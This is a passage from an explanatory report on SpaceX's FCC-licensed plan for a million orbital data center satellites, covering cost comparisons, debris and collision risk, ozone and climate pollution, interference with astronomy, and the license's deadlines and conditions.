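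BCG then assumes that launch costs fall by 67 percent and satellite weight by half. Computing in orbit still costs 1.8 times as much as on the ground at a 30 percent failure rate, and 1.5 times as much at 10 percent. In BCG's best case, with Starship working as planned and a 5 percent failure rate, the ratio is 1.1. The ratio is below 1 in Forethought's cheaper scenarios, partly because Forethought assumes that the operator loses individual chips, while BCG expects some failures to end the whole satellite's working life.

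Bain & Company, another consulting firm, estimates that a 100 MW constellation would cost only about 50 percent more per kilowatt than a ground facility today. That is probably too low, because Bain assumes that a Falcon 9 launch costs about $600 per kilogram, less than half of what Forethought, SemiAnalysis and BCG assume. Bain expects a gigawatt to take roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 flights of about 23 tonnes each, which would cost $14 billion at $600 per kilogram and $35 billion at $1,500. *The $200/kg Threshold* argues that launch has to become much cheaper for orbit to compete. Bain thinks so too, and puts the price needed at around $50 to $100 per kilogram.

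Some cost ratios look worse for orbit because they leave out the chips. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) gives costs of about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, excluding computing hardware, which is a ratio of 4.4. Adding Forethought's figure of $25.60 per watt for hardware to both costs lowers the ratio to 2.4.

The highest estimate came from Google's head of data center energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, who said in November that an orbital data center could cost 100 times as much as one on the ground, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief* and TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. That might be true of a single test satellite. For a full gigawatt, based on Forethought's figure for the cost on the ground, it would mean nearly $3.8 trillion, about 30 times the result of Forethought's model at today's launch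 cost.

| Source | Cost in orbit compared with the ground, 2026 | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 2.7 to 3.3 times, with its model at $1,500 per kg | None apparent |
| Turyshev | No overall ratio, but launch alone exceeds the allowance | Works at a NASA laboratory, with no apparent commercial stake |
| Nishball and colleagues | 3.6 to 4.4 times | SemiAnalysis sells the cost model |
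| BCG | 2.5 to 3 times | Sells advice to companies and governments |
| Bain & Company | 1.5 times | Sells advice to companies |
| The Futurum Group | 4.4 times, without chips | Has an arm that covers stocks, Futurum Equities |
| Google's energy chief | Up to 100 times | Google runs data centers on Earth and is testing chips for orbit |

These interests don't explain the results very well. BCG and Bain are in the same business, yet their estimates for today differ by a factor of about two. Several of the organizations would benefit from interest in orbital data centers, but all of them find that orbit is more expensive now. The finding about 2026 is therefore fairly secure. The forecasts are much less so, because they all assume that Starship will become cheap.

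The engineer Andrew McCalip gave one of the more favorable opinions in March. He told Ars Technica that the economics were "really close" and that this was not a bad position for someone who owns both SpaceX and xAI, according to Six Colors' *Are orbital data centers economically viable?* (2026). Common ownership helps because fewer companies add a profit margin, but it doesn't lower the cost of materials, labor and chips.

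These comparisons cover only cost, but a company also needs to know what customers would pay. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) describes space data centers as technically feasible but not yet competitive on cost, and it leaves a full comparison, including revenue, for future work.

### Reasons to pay more

BCG expects orbital data centers to win 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040 despite their higher cost. Some of that demand is plausible because orbit could offer other advantages. A government might pay extra to process tax or health records without sending them through another country's networks, and satellite operators already have reasons to process images in orbit.

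But the largest market BCG identifies is AI work that can tolerate a delay, such as translating documents in bulk. This work could run in orbit because it can tolerate a delay, but that gives customers no reason to pay 1.5 times as much to run it there. It could also run at a cheap, remote site on Earth.

An earlier start is a better reason to pay more for computing in orbit. SemiAnalysis estimates that bringing 200 MW into service six months sooner is worth $400 to $500 million, or $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt. At 40 kg per kilowatt, that would raise Turyshev's allowance by $50 to $60 per kilogram. A company facing a five-year wait for a grid connection might therefore accept a considerably more expensive satellite.

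However, the satellite would have to start running before the fastest alternative on the ground, which may not need to wait for a grid connection. xAI brought its Memphis site into service in 122 days by using its own gas generators.

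## Collisions and debris

Debris involves three separate risks, though critics of SpaceX's plan often treat it as a single danger. Small fragments can puncture panels and radiators, whole satellites can collide, and the wreckage can cause further collisions.

### Small debris

The expected number of hits is

N = F × A × T

F is the flux, the number of fragments that cross one square meter in a year. A is the exposed area in square meters and T is the time in years. The chance of avoiding any hit is e^−N. In the August paper, Turyshev advises engineers to take the flux for their exact orbit from NASA's debris model, but a rough average is enough to show the scale.

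More than a million fragments between 1 and 10 cm across occupy low Earth orbit, according to European Space Agency figures cited in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*. SpaceX puts the volume between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km at 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers. If a million fragments were spread evenly through that volume and struck at 7.5 km per second, a satellite would take about 0.0002 hits per square meter per year.

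SpaceX has told the FCC that a Starmind satellite has a total area of 800 square meters and a mass of 3,000 kg, according to Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*. A flat panel presents half its area on average to fragments from random directions. The satellite would therefore take about 0.08 hits a year, or 0.4 over five years, which gives it a one in three chance of at least one hit. (The filed mass is also well above the 1.7 to 2.1 tonnes that SpaceX's published ratio implies. It works out to 25 kg per kilowatt of average computing power, though SpaceX may have filed a cautious upper figure.)

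Most hits would be on the solar panels, where a fragment would make a hole and disable some of the cells. A puncture would be more serious in the 110-square-meter radiator, which would take about 0.011 hits a year. Without protection, about 1 percent of the satellites would lose coolant each year. Turyshev allows a 100 kW satellite a 1 to 3 percent yearly chance of total loss from all causes, and radiator hits alone would use up much of that allowance. Fragments smaller than 1 cm, which are far more numerous, add to the risk, so AI1 needs the redundant loops and shielding that SpaceX has promised.

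Steering does little to prevent hits from small debris. *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) reports that ground stations typically track only debris of 10 cm or more, about 10,000 pieces. A 1 cm ball of aluminum is too small to track, but at 7.5 km per second it has as much energy as a one-tonne car at 32 km/h.

*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* also warns that a data center kilometers across could not easily steer clear of even the larger pieces of debris. At the flux above, 15 square kilometers of panels would be hit about 1,500 times a year.

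### Collisions between satellites

If satellites move independently through the same region, the number of close approaches grows roughly with the square of the number of satellites, because any two could collide. Ten satellites make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Adding a million satellites to the 14,500 or so that were active in mid-2026 would result in about 70 times as many satellites and 4,900 times as many pairs.

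Starlink satellites made roughly 300,000 avoidance maneuvers in 2025, or about 40 each, according to New Space Economy's *Debris or Destiny* (2026). The latest figure, from an August 2026 article in Science quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), is one maneuver every 75 seconds, or about 420,000 a year. That is still around 40 per satellite, so the total has so far grown in proportion to the number of satellites, not to its square.

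According to Scientific American's *The battle for the night sky*, each Starlink satellite predicts its path for the next 48 hours every ten minutes and compares it with a US military database of other objects. If a collision looks possible, the satellite fires its thrusters until the risk is below 1 in 30 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000.

Hugh Lewis, a debris researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the magazine that a million data center satellites would have to make a billion maneuvers a year, which he called "ridiculous". DSHR's Blog (2026) scaled up Starlink's rate to one maneuver every 125 milliseconds, or about 250 million a year. Even the higher total is fewer than three maneuvers a day for each satellite, and the satellites decide on maneuvers automatically.

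The risk that remains after each maneuver is a bigger problem. If the chance of a collision is still 1 in 30 million, 300,000 maneuvers a year would lead to about one collision per century, and a billion would lead to about 33 a year. The true risk is often below the limit, and SpaceX could choose a stricter one. But to keep the total number of collisions at today's level, it would have to cut the risk per maneuver by a factor of more than 3,000.

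SpaceX could also prevent many close approaches by arranging the satellites well. In its March layout, each sun-synchronous ring has its own altitude, about 1.7 km from the next, and the satellites within a ring follow one another without meeting. The square rule does not apply to these satellites as long as they all stay in position. The groups at 30 degrees to the equator are harder to manage because 30 rings share each altitude and cross one another. Samantha Lawler, who studied Starlink's orbits, expected a clever arrangement but found that "It's just random!", as quoted in DSHR's Blog's *Data Centers In Spaaaace!* (2025).

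SpaceX told the FCC that the constellation would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. The arithmetic is right if each ring is a tube 1 km wide, but the share of space occupied is a poor measure of safety. Satellites took up far less space in 2009, when a working Iridium satellite collided with a dead Russian one. Scientific American cites a 2022 study that found room for 12.6 million satellites between 200 and 900 km, but only if they kept to an almost perfectly ordered system.

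### Why altitude matters

At about 500 km, the thin air slows a dead satellite enough to bring it down within years. The air is much thinner near 1,000 km, the top of SpaceX's authorized range, and debris there can stay up for centuries. Lewis estimates that debris at 2,000 km can last 100,000 years.

Two past events show how a few hundred kilometers of altitude can affect how long debris stays in orbit. China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 missile test, scattering more than 3,500 fragments between 800 and 1,000 km. About 2,100 are still in orbit, according to Gopalan and Honnappa. The 2009 collision at 790 km produced more than 2,300 cataloged fragments, of which about 700 remain.

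SpaceX accepts the argument for lower orbits for Starlink. *SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites* reports that the company is moving about 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 km for safety. SatNews (2026) reported that in January 2026 the FCC put off a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites planned for orbits above 600 km. Ten months later, the FCC authorized data centers at altitudes up to 1,002 km.

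The upper half of SpaceX's March layout is centered on an altitude of about 975 km. Darren McKnight of LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit, told Scientific American that this is one of the two most worrying altitudes because of discarded rocket stages the size of school buses. He put the chance of a collision there in 2026 at 29 percent.

The Starmind satellites have two to four times as much area for their weight as current Starlinks, so air drag would bring dead ones down faster. But greenhouse gases cool and thin the upper atmosphere, which weakens the drag. Matthew Brown of the University of Birmingham and his colleagues found that this could cut the number of satellites that can orbit safely by up to half.

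### The crowded dawn-dusk orbit

Most proposed orbital data centers would use the same dawn-dusk orbit, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren't as Wild as They Sound*. Weather and imaging satellites use other sun-synchronous orbits, which cross the dawn-dusk orbit near the poles.

Smith (2026) explains in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that operators can choose either direction around this orbit. Satellites travelling in opposite directions at the same altitude would meet almost head-on above the equator, at about 15 km per second.

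Ezra Feilden, Starcloud's chief technology officer, has warned that if even a few operators choose a different orbital direction from the rest, "head-on collisions are essentially guaranteed", according to City Journal's *Data Centers in Space*. He estimated that one collision would release as much energy as 40 tons of TNT, which is about right for two 3-tonne satellites. An operator that used both directions to spread out the eclipse season would therefore have to keep the two groups of satellites at different altitudes. Competing operators would need to agree on a direction before they launched large numbers of satellites.

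### Whether collisions would cascade

If collisions create fragments faster than air drag removes them, the fragments cause more collisions and the amount of debris keeps growing. This is called the Kessler syndrome. It would probably take years or decades, not the few hours it takes in the film *Gravity*.

Lewis's July 2026 study is the most direct test of SpaceX's plan. For each constellation, he calculated the largest number of satellites that could operate without causing debris fragments to increase without limit. Starmind exceeded that number both when Lewis used the size of a current Starlink satellite and when he used SpaceX's figures of 3,000 kg and 800 square meters.

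Most of his assumptions favor SpaceX. He assumes that there is no existing debris and there are no satellites outside the constellation, that maneuvers prevent 99 percent of collisions, and that only 1 percent of satellites fail, while the rest stay under control until they re-enter the atmosphere.

At 700 km, Lewis's limit is 16,824 satellites the size of a current Starlink in each 10 km layer of altitude. SpaceX's lower two groups would put about 85,000 satellites in each layer, five times the limit. By a rough calculation with Lewis's formula, eliminating every failure would raise the limit by only about 30 percent. SpaceX would also have to avoid more than 99.7 percent of collisions, and its satellites would be much bigger targets than the ones in this calculation.

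Lewis may overstate the risk by assuming that any fragment heavy enough to destroy a satellite does so wherever it hits, producing 112 more fragments of that kind. A Starmind satellite is mostly thin panel, and a fragment that passed through the panel might leave the rest intact. The study does not predict how soon the debris would become a serious problem, because "runaway" describes growth over unlimited time.

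SpaceX's planned 15,000 satellites for mobile phone service would stay below the runaway limit, partly because they would fly lower, where drag clears debris sooner, as Universe Today's *Are Mega Constellations Sleepwalking Low Earth Orbit Into Runaway Chaos* explains. But a data center constellation could exceed the limit with far fewer than a million satellites. Cowboy Space's Stampede, with 20,000 in dawn-dusk orbits above 700 km, would do so if its satellites are as large as current Starlinks.

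In Gopalan and Honnappa's model, each satellite can handle only so many close approaches at once, so it misses a growing share of them as debris increases. The same launch rate can then lead to either a low or a high level of debris, depending on what happened before. After a jump to the high level, the debris won't clear until operators cut launches well below the rate that caused the jump.

More reliable collision avoidance helps at first but makes recovery harder. In one example, reducing the basic failure rate of maneuvers from 10 percent to 0.5 percent lets operators launch 56 percent more satellites before the jump. To recover afterward, they have to cut launches by 39 percent, compared with 15 percent at the higher failure rate. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real orbit.

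In this model, the fragment count can also stay low for some time after the launch rate becomes unsustainable. The Secure World Foundation, which works on space sustainability, asked the FCC to approve the constellation in phases, with clear performance tests before each expansion (Secure World Foundation's *SWF Filing* (2026)). That is sensible, but if Gopalan and Honnappa are right, a low fragment count is not enough to justify the next phase.

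### SpaceX's reply and the failure rate it needs

SpaceX told the FCC that its competitors had exaggerated the risk by assuming unrealistic orbits and failure rates. It plans to release satellites at low altitude, check them before raising them, steer them automatically, and keep enough propellant for disposal. It publishes its satellites' predicted positions about once an hour. Its best evidence is Starlink's record of only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation.

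That record is impressive, but it looks somewhat better than it should because drag has already removed earlier failed satellites from Starlink's low orbits. Lewis cites a failure rate of 1.3 percent for all Starlinks launched, though few of those failures stopped a satellite from steering or leaving orbit. At around 1,000 km, almost every satellite that died would still be in orbit decades later.

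The table assumes that SpaceX replaces 200,000 satellites a year, half of them in the upper two groups, and that no dead satellite in those groups comes down within ten years.

| Satellites that die before disposal | Dead satellites per year | Left in the upper orbits after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3%, all Starlink failures | 2,600 | 13,000 |
| 1%, the rate Lewis assumes | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 1,000 |
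| 0.025%, one per 20,000 satellite-years | 50 | 250 |

A 99 percent success rate, which is good by present standards, would therefore be far too low. To leave no more than about 100 dead satellites in the upper orbits after ten years, SpaceX would need a rate of 99.99 percent. It could make the task much easier by giving up those orbits. The FCC requires SpaceX to report twice a year how many satellites it has removed from operation, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), so outsiders will have some evidence of its performance.

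The Secure World Foundation warned that moving old satellites into long-lived disposal orbits would fill regions that are now fairly empty, and that nobody knows how to deal with failed attempts to send satellites into orbit around the Sun. Bringing satellites down into the atmosphere avoids both problems but adds to air pollution.

Automatic steering also has to work continuously. Lawler and colleagues estimate that if every satellite lost control today, perhaps in a severe solar storm, a collision would follow in less than three days. In an early version of their study, they estimated 121 days for 2018. A faulty software update could have a similar effect on a fleet that depends on one company's system.

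### A fee for using orbits

An operator gets all the revenue from a new satellite, but other operators bear part of the collision risk. City Journal describes a 2020 proposal by the economists Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine to correct this with an annual fee for each satellite. The fee would be higher in crowded orbits, giving operators a reason to choose safer ones and to remove old satellites promptly. The economists estimated that the best fee would reach about $235,000 per satellite per year by 2040, and that charging it would more than quadruple the long-run value of the satellite industry.

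A fee of that size would seriously weaken the economic case for orbital data centers. One gigawatt takes about 8,300 AI1 satellites, and their fees would total $9.8 billion over five years. In Forethought's scenario with launches at $100 per kilogram, that would raise the cost from $35 billion to about $45 billion, more than in any of its ground scenarios. But the economists made their estimate before anyone proposed a million data center satellites, and the right fee for an AI1 would depend on its size and altitude.

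SpaceX would own most of the satellites in orbit, so it would bear much of the damage from its collisions. That gives it a strong reason to be careful even without a fee. But its satellites would last about five years, while debris at an altitude of about 1,000 km lasts for centuries, so later users would also bear much of the damage.

The proposal also depends on countries charging similar fees. Otherwise, operators could get their licenses in countries that charged nothing, and the United States would have little reason to charge SpaceX while China launched its own constellations without a fee.

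## Air pollution, the night sky and the US license

SpaceX's constellation would pollute the upper atmosphere and disrupt astronomy even if none of its satellites collided. The FCC declined to rule on either problem when it authorized the constellation in November 2026.

### What launches and reentries do to ozone

Rain washes most pollution from cars and chimneys out of the air within days or weeks, but pollution high above the weather can stay there for years. Pultarova (2026) reports in *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* that space sustainability researcher Aaron Boley considers launches and reentries practically the only human activities that put material directly into the upper atmosphere.

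The main concern is the ozone layer, roughly 15 to 35 km up, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Anything that returns from orbit heats the air in front of it to thousands of degrees, and some of the nitrogen and oxygen in that air combines into nitric oxide (NO). If the nitric oxide sinks into the ozone layer, it destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

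The second step releases the nitric oxide again, so one molecule can destroy many molecules of ozone. NO and NO₂, together called nitrogen oxides, form whether the spacecraft burns up or lands safely, so a reusable Starship upper stage would produce them on every return.

Satellites also leave metal behind when they burn up. Most satellite bodies are largely aluminum, which probably turns into aluminum oxide particles. Chlorine from old refrigerants and spray cans can react on the surface of these particles and turn into forms that attack ozone.

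Rocket engines emit soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Soot from launches has about 540 times the climate effect of soot from ships, cars and power plants, according to *SpaceX Starlink and other satellite megaconstellations are creating an 'unregulated geoengineering experiment'*. Starship burns methane, which should produce less soot than the kerosene in a Falcon 9, but researchers have few measurements of either fuel's soot at high altitude.

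### More than 150 times the launch emissions of 2025

Eloise Marais and Connor Barker, atmospheric chemists at University College London, made the most direct estimate for SpaceX's plan. Tangermann reported their results three days before the FCC's decision. They calculated that SpaceX would need at least 5,000 Starship launches a year, compared with about 330 orbital launches worldwide in 2025. Total launch emissions would be more than 150 times the 2025 level, and returning spacecraft would produce up to 150 times as much nitrogen oxide.

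A rough calculation supports the first figure. A Starship burns about 5,000 tonnes of propellant, ten times as much as a Falcon 9, so fifteen times as many launches would burn 150 times as much. The launch rate is also plausible. Replacing 200,000 satellites a year with 5,000 flights would mean carrying 40 per flight, or 120 tonnes at the 3 tonnes per satellite that SpaceX gave the FCC.

If SpaceX's satellites are as light as its published ratio implies, the company might need only half as many flights, and launch emissions would be about 75 times the 2025 level. Even a small, one-gigawatt constellation would take about 8,300 satellites, or some 210 flights. If SpaceX made those flights in one year, they would emit about six times as much as all the launches of 2025.

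A 150-fold increase in emissions would not do 150 times the damage to ozone, because most of Starship's exhaust is water vapor and carbon dioxide. Some of today's rockets have solid-fuel boosters, which release chlorine and aluminum oxide and do far more harm per tonne. The nitrogen oxides from reentry are a more direct threat to ozone. Marais and Barker estimated that Starships could release as much of them each year as a European country, but this estimate is less certain because it had to be based on older work about the Space Shuttle.

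SpaceX has not disclosed what the satellites are made of, so the researchers could not estimate metal pollution. It is also unclear how much nitrogen oxide the Super Heavy booster will produce. "The kind of information that's needed isn't there," Marais told Scientific American.

The missing estimate of metal content could matter a great deal. If 200,000 satellites weighing two to three tonnes each burned up every year, 400,000 to 600,000 tonnes of material would enter the atmosphere. Meteoroids and cosmic dust bring in very roughly 15,000 tonnes a year, and little of that is aluminum. AI1 seems to consist mostly of solar panels and radiators, so it may contain more silicon and carbon fiber than a typical satellite, but only SpaceX can say how much of it is metal.

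Marais's group normally feeds such emissions into GEOS-Chem, a computer model of atmospheric chemistry, and then calculates the effect on climate (Marais Research Group, *The impact of satellite megaconstellations on atmospheric composition and climate*). *Defining the environmental impacts of satellite megaconstellation missions* (Barker, Marais and Eastham, 2025) does this for the much smaller space industry of this decade. It estimates that by the summer of 2029, all launches and reentries together would change the Earth's energy balance by −3.38 milliwatts per square meter, a slight cooling. In the model, soot warms the climate much less than simpler estimates suggest, and the cooling effect of ozone loss is larger.

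That is a tiny effect, since the carbon dioxide people have added to the air contributes more than 2,000 milliwatts of warming. An effect 100 times as large would be significant. But multiplying the 2029 result by 100 would not give a reliable estimate, because Starship's exhaust differs from that of today's rockets and the chemistry may not respond in proportion. Pultarova reports that scientists do not know the precise reactions or whether the atmosphere has tipping points.

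Tangermann's headline calls the plan an "environmental catastrophe", which overstates the evidence. Marais and Barker show that the increase in pollution would be enormous and that its consequences are largely unknown, which is a good reason to demand the missing data before SpaceX launches hundreds of thousands of satellites.

### Gas turbines cause pollution too

Forethought expects orbital data centers to cause fewer ongoing environmental harms than data centers that use grid electricity or their own gas generators. Pultarova cites a forecast that AI data centers could use up to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030 and notes that power companies are building new fossil-fuel plants and keeping old ones open to supply them.

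An efficient gas power plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so running one gigawatt of chips for five years would release about 17.5 million tonnes, not counting cooling or gas leaks. Burning the methane in one Starship produces about 3,000 tonnes. By this rough comparison, the 210 flights for an orbital gigawatt would release about 0.6 million tonnes, less than a twentieth as much.

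Some estimates are far less favorable to orbit. Scientific American's *It’s time to speak out against the unchecked growth of satellite megaconstellations*, an opinion piece, says each Starship launch has the same effect as 76,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At that rate, 210 flights would equal 16 million tonnes, almost as much as the gas plant. Burning the fuel accounts for only 4 percent of the effect, and making the propellant adds much less than the rest, so most of it would have to come from the warming effect of other exhaust at high altitude, which is poorly understood. The lower figure leaves out that warming entirely, so the true figure is probably between the two. Orbit probably has a climate advantage over gas, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

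The two kinds of pollution also harm people in different ways. Gas turbines release nitrogen oxides where people breathe, and these irritate the lungs and help form smog. SpaceX is responsible for some of this pollution because it now owns xAI's gas-powered site in Memphis. Nobody breathes the nitrogen oxides from a reentry, but they could thin the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet light reach people all over the world.

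A ground data center could also run on solar panels and batteries, which would avoid both gas turbines and rocket launches. In Forethought's model, this setup costs 13 percent more than a grid connection. The environmental case for orbital data centers is therefore strongest if companies would otherwise burn gas, and rather weak if they could afford solar power on the ground.

### Trails across telescope images

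Satellites interfere with astronomy when they reflect sunlight into telescopes at night. If a million satellites were spread evenly around the Earth at the altitudes in SpaceX's March layout, about 58,000 would be above the horizon at any moment. About 7,700 of those would be more than 30 degrees up, where astronomers do most of their observing. By comparison, a person can see only a few thousand stars on a clear, dark night.

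Many of the satellites would be in the Earth's shadow late at night, but higher ones stay in sunlight longer. In the tropics, a satellite directly overhead at 480 km, the altitude of many Starlinks, goes dark about 15 minutes after full astronomical night begins. One at 975 km stays lit until about 50 minutes after night begins.

In 2020, Olivier Hainaut and Andrew Williams of the European Southern Observatory (ESO) estimated how 26,000 planned satellites would affect telescopes. They found that satellites could ruin up to 3 percent of the long exposures taken during twilight by ESO's Very Large Telescope in Chile, and fewer than 0.5 percent of its short ones. The effect would be much worse for telescopes that photograph a wide area of sky. At the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, an American telescope in Chile, satellites could severely affect 30 to 50 percent of exposures at some times of the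 year and night.

A million satellites would be 38 times as many as the ESO estimate assumed. If the number of trails grew in proportion, about two-thirds of the long twilight exposures in that estimate would contain at least one trail, as would about one in six of the short ones. This extrapolation is rough because the orbits and the satellites differ. By a similar calculation, a 30-second Rubin exposure of the sky directly overhead would contain about 20 trails if the satellites were in sunlight.

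The true numbers for Chile could be higher. Satellites in an orbit tilted 30 degrees never go beyond 30 degrees of latitude, and they are most crowded near that limit, where they turn back toward the equator. Rubin is at 30 degrees south and the Very Large Telescope is at about 25. At the Very Large Telescope's latitude, satellites in SpaceX's 30-degree orbits would be more than twice as dense as if they were spread evenly.

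Astronomers can remove some satellite trails with software, but they lose whatever was behind the trails, and a very bright one can spoil more of the image beyond the trail itself. Samantha Lawler is worried about the twilight searches for near-Earth asteroids, which are the hardest to adapt because astronomers cannot wait for the satellites to go dark.

A 70 m AI1 satellite at 700 km would look like a point of light to the naked eye, because it would appear about a third as wide as the smallest detail a person can make out. Its panels have around three times the area of a Starlink V3's solar array, so with the same surface and angle it would reflect three times as much light. Distance offsets part of this, since a satellite at 700 km looks about half as bright as the same one at 480 km, and at 975 km about a quarter as bright. A single AI1 might therefore look little brighter than a Starlink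 V3. The number of satellites is a bigger problem than the brightness of each one.

### How SpaceX could dim the satellites

SpaceX has dimmed its Starlink satellites with dark paint and with a mirror-like film that reflects sunlight away from the ground. It also angles their solar panels away from the Sun when the satellites cross the line between day and night. Scientific American expects the company to do something similar for its data centers, and notes that a visualization accompanying an August study of the future night sky assumed no dimming.

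The paint and film should work just as well on a data center, but angling the panels would not. A Starlink satellite only has to angle its panels briefly, as it crosses the line between day and night, while a data center in a dawn-dusk orbit stays above that line permanently and needs full power all the time.

In the dawn-dusk orbit, however, panels that face the Sun have their unlit backs toward the night side of the Earth. The frame, the radiator and light reflected from the Earth would still make the satellites visible to telescopes, but they could be much dimmer than their size suggests. The satellites at 30 degrees are harder to hide because someone looking east after sunset would often see the sunlit front of their panels. Giving up those orbits would help astronomers and spare SpaceX the heavy batteries that the long eclipses require.

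The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites be fainter than magnitude 7, just too faint to see with the naked eye. Satellites that meet this limit would still leave trails in images from large telescopes, which can photograph objects millions of times fainter.

Satellites can also interfere with radio astronomy. In 2024, a team using LOFAR, a European radio telescope, found that newer Starlink satellites unintentionally leaked up to 32 times as much radio noise as older ones. A satellite with more than 100 kW of fast electronics would need very good shielding.

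### From the application to the approval

SpaceX filed its application on January 30, 2026. Scientific American noted at the time that the application gave few details and omitted the satellites' size, exact orbits and cost. SpaceX also asked the FCC to skip its usual processing round, in which competitors can apply for the same frequencies. SpaceX argued in the application that its record of fast launches made the benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative".

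The FCC opened the application for comment on February 4 and set deadlines of March 6 for objections, March 16 for SpaceX's answer and March 23 for replies. Critics had to file their objections to the million satellites before SpaceX had shown the public a design.

Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society objected, citing concerns that included radio interference, crowded orbits and the environment. The Secure World Foundation asked for a thorough technical review that would also cover pollution and astronomy. SpaceX dismissed some environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering". The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) quoted that phrase in its reply and argued that SpaceX's answer was incomplete.

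In July, environmental groups petitioned for a full environmental impact review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the likely environmental effects of major decisions before making them, but the FCC had long treated most satellite licenses as exempt. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC's license for 7,500 Starlink satellites. The International Dark-Sky Association had challenged the license, arguing that the agency should have assessed the environmental effects first.

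The FCC then went further and voted to exempt satellite licensing from NEPA reviews, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026), published on October 1. That was less than three months after the petition and eight weeks before the FCC approved SpaceX's constellation.

On November 25, the FCC approved SpaceX's deployment of one million satellites for data centers. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said the approval "opens a bold new frontier" for computing, according to Newsweek. PBS News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reported skepticism and alarm among some scientists. The lack of an environmental review was a main complaint in Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026). The environmental law group Earthjustice also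 criticized the FCC over the missing review, according to Grossman's *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (2026).

### What the license requires

The FCC's order allows six combinations of altitude and orbital tilt. The satellites must communicate mainly by laser. They may use two radio bands, 18.8–19.3 GHz down to Earth and 28.6–29.1 GHz up to the satellites, but only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX must stop any transmissions that cause documented harmful interference until it has fixed the problem, and it cannot claim protection from interference by others, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. These conditions largely answer the objections about radio.

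SpaceX wanted no fixed deadlines, but the FCC set four. The table shows how fast SpaceX would have to add satellites to meet each deadline, not counting replacements.

| Deadline | Satellites in orbit | Average added per year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

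The early deadlines are lenient and the later ones extremely demanding. The FCC's traditional rule gives an operator six years to launch half of a constellation and nine to finish it. SpaceX has twelve and fourteen, the same schedule that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies, uses for large constellations. But in the final two years of that schedule, SpaceX would have to add half a million satellites and replace about 100,000 that had reached the end of their five-year lives. That is around 300,000 satellites a year, 75 times Starlink's present production.

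According to Newsweek, the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites. When an operator misses a deadline, the FCC normally limits it to the satellites it already has in orbit, so SpaceX risks little by asking for too many.

The license lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in 2027, the license will expire in 2042, two years after the last deadline. SpaceX will have to renew the license to keep the constellation running beyond that.

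The FCC's order is labeled "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). Among other things, the FCC deferred SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere. The FCC could judge that request better if it knew how much metal the satellites would release by burning up.

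The FCC said that any pollution or effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. That seems narrower than its position in 2022, when it licensed 7,500 Starlink satellites on the condition that SpaceX work with the National Science Foundation to protect optical astronomy.

The order's number begins with "DA", the FCC's prefix for decisions its staff make on the commissioners' behalf. Opponents normally have 30 days to ask the commissioners to review such a decision, which in this case means until late December 2026, and they must do so before they can go to court. The 2024 court ruling and the October exemption make an environmental challenge difficult, although opponents could challenge the exemption itself.

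### What the approval says about feasibility

The FCC's approval is almost no evidence that orbital data centers will work. The agency examined radio use and plans for avoiding debris. It did not have to decide whether the radiators are big enough, the chips will last or anyone can make money from the data centers. A single working satellite by 2033 would meet the first deadline.

Licensed constellations have failed before. In 1997, the FCC authorized Teledesic, a company backed by Bill Gates, to operate 840 internet satellites. Teledesic launched one test satellite and stopped work in 2002.

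The approval lets SpaceX build toward a large constellation without the risk that the FCC will reject it outright, and it gives competitors reason to expect similar treatment. The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies with such plans, five of them American, and only SpaceX has a license so far. SpaceX still needs the FAA's permission for many more Starship flights.

### Gaps between regulators

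In June, Brookings argued that companies could exploit gaps between the agencies that regulate space. These agencies include the FCC, the FAA and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which protects the government's satellite communications. Brookings wanted the agencies to form a joint task force to examine the environmental effects, competition and whether the technology is feasible.

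The FCC's decision five months later supports the environmental part of this argument. The FAA studies air quality and wildlife around each launch site, but it does not license the burning up of old satellites. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, does not cover rocket exhaust. No agency is clearly responsible for the combined effect of thousands of launches and hundreds of thousands of reentries. The American Astronomical Society made the same point about telescopes when it urged the FCC to consider astronomy "in the absence of another licensing agency" that could.

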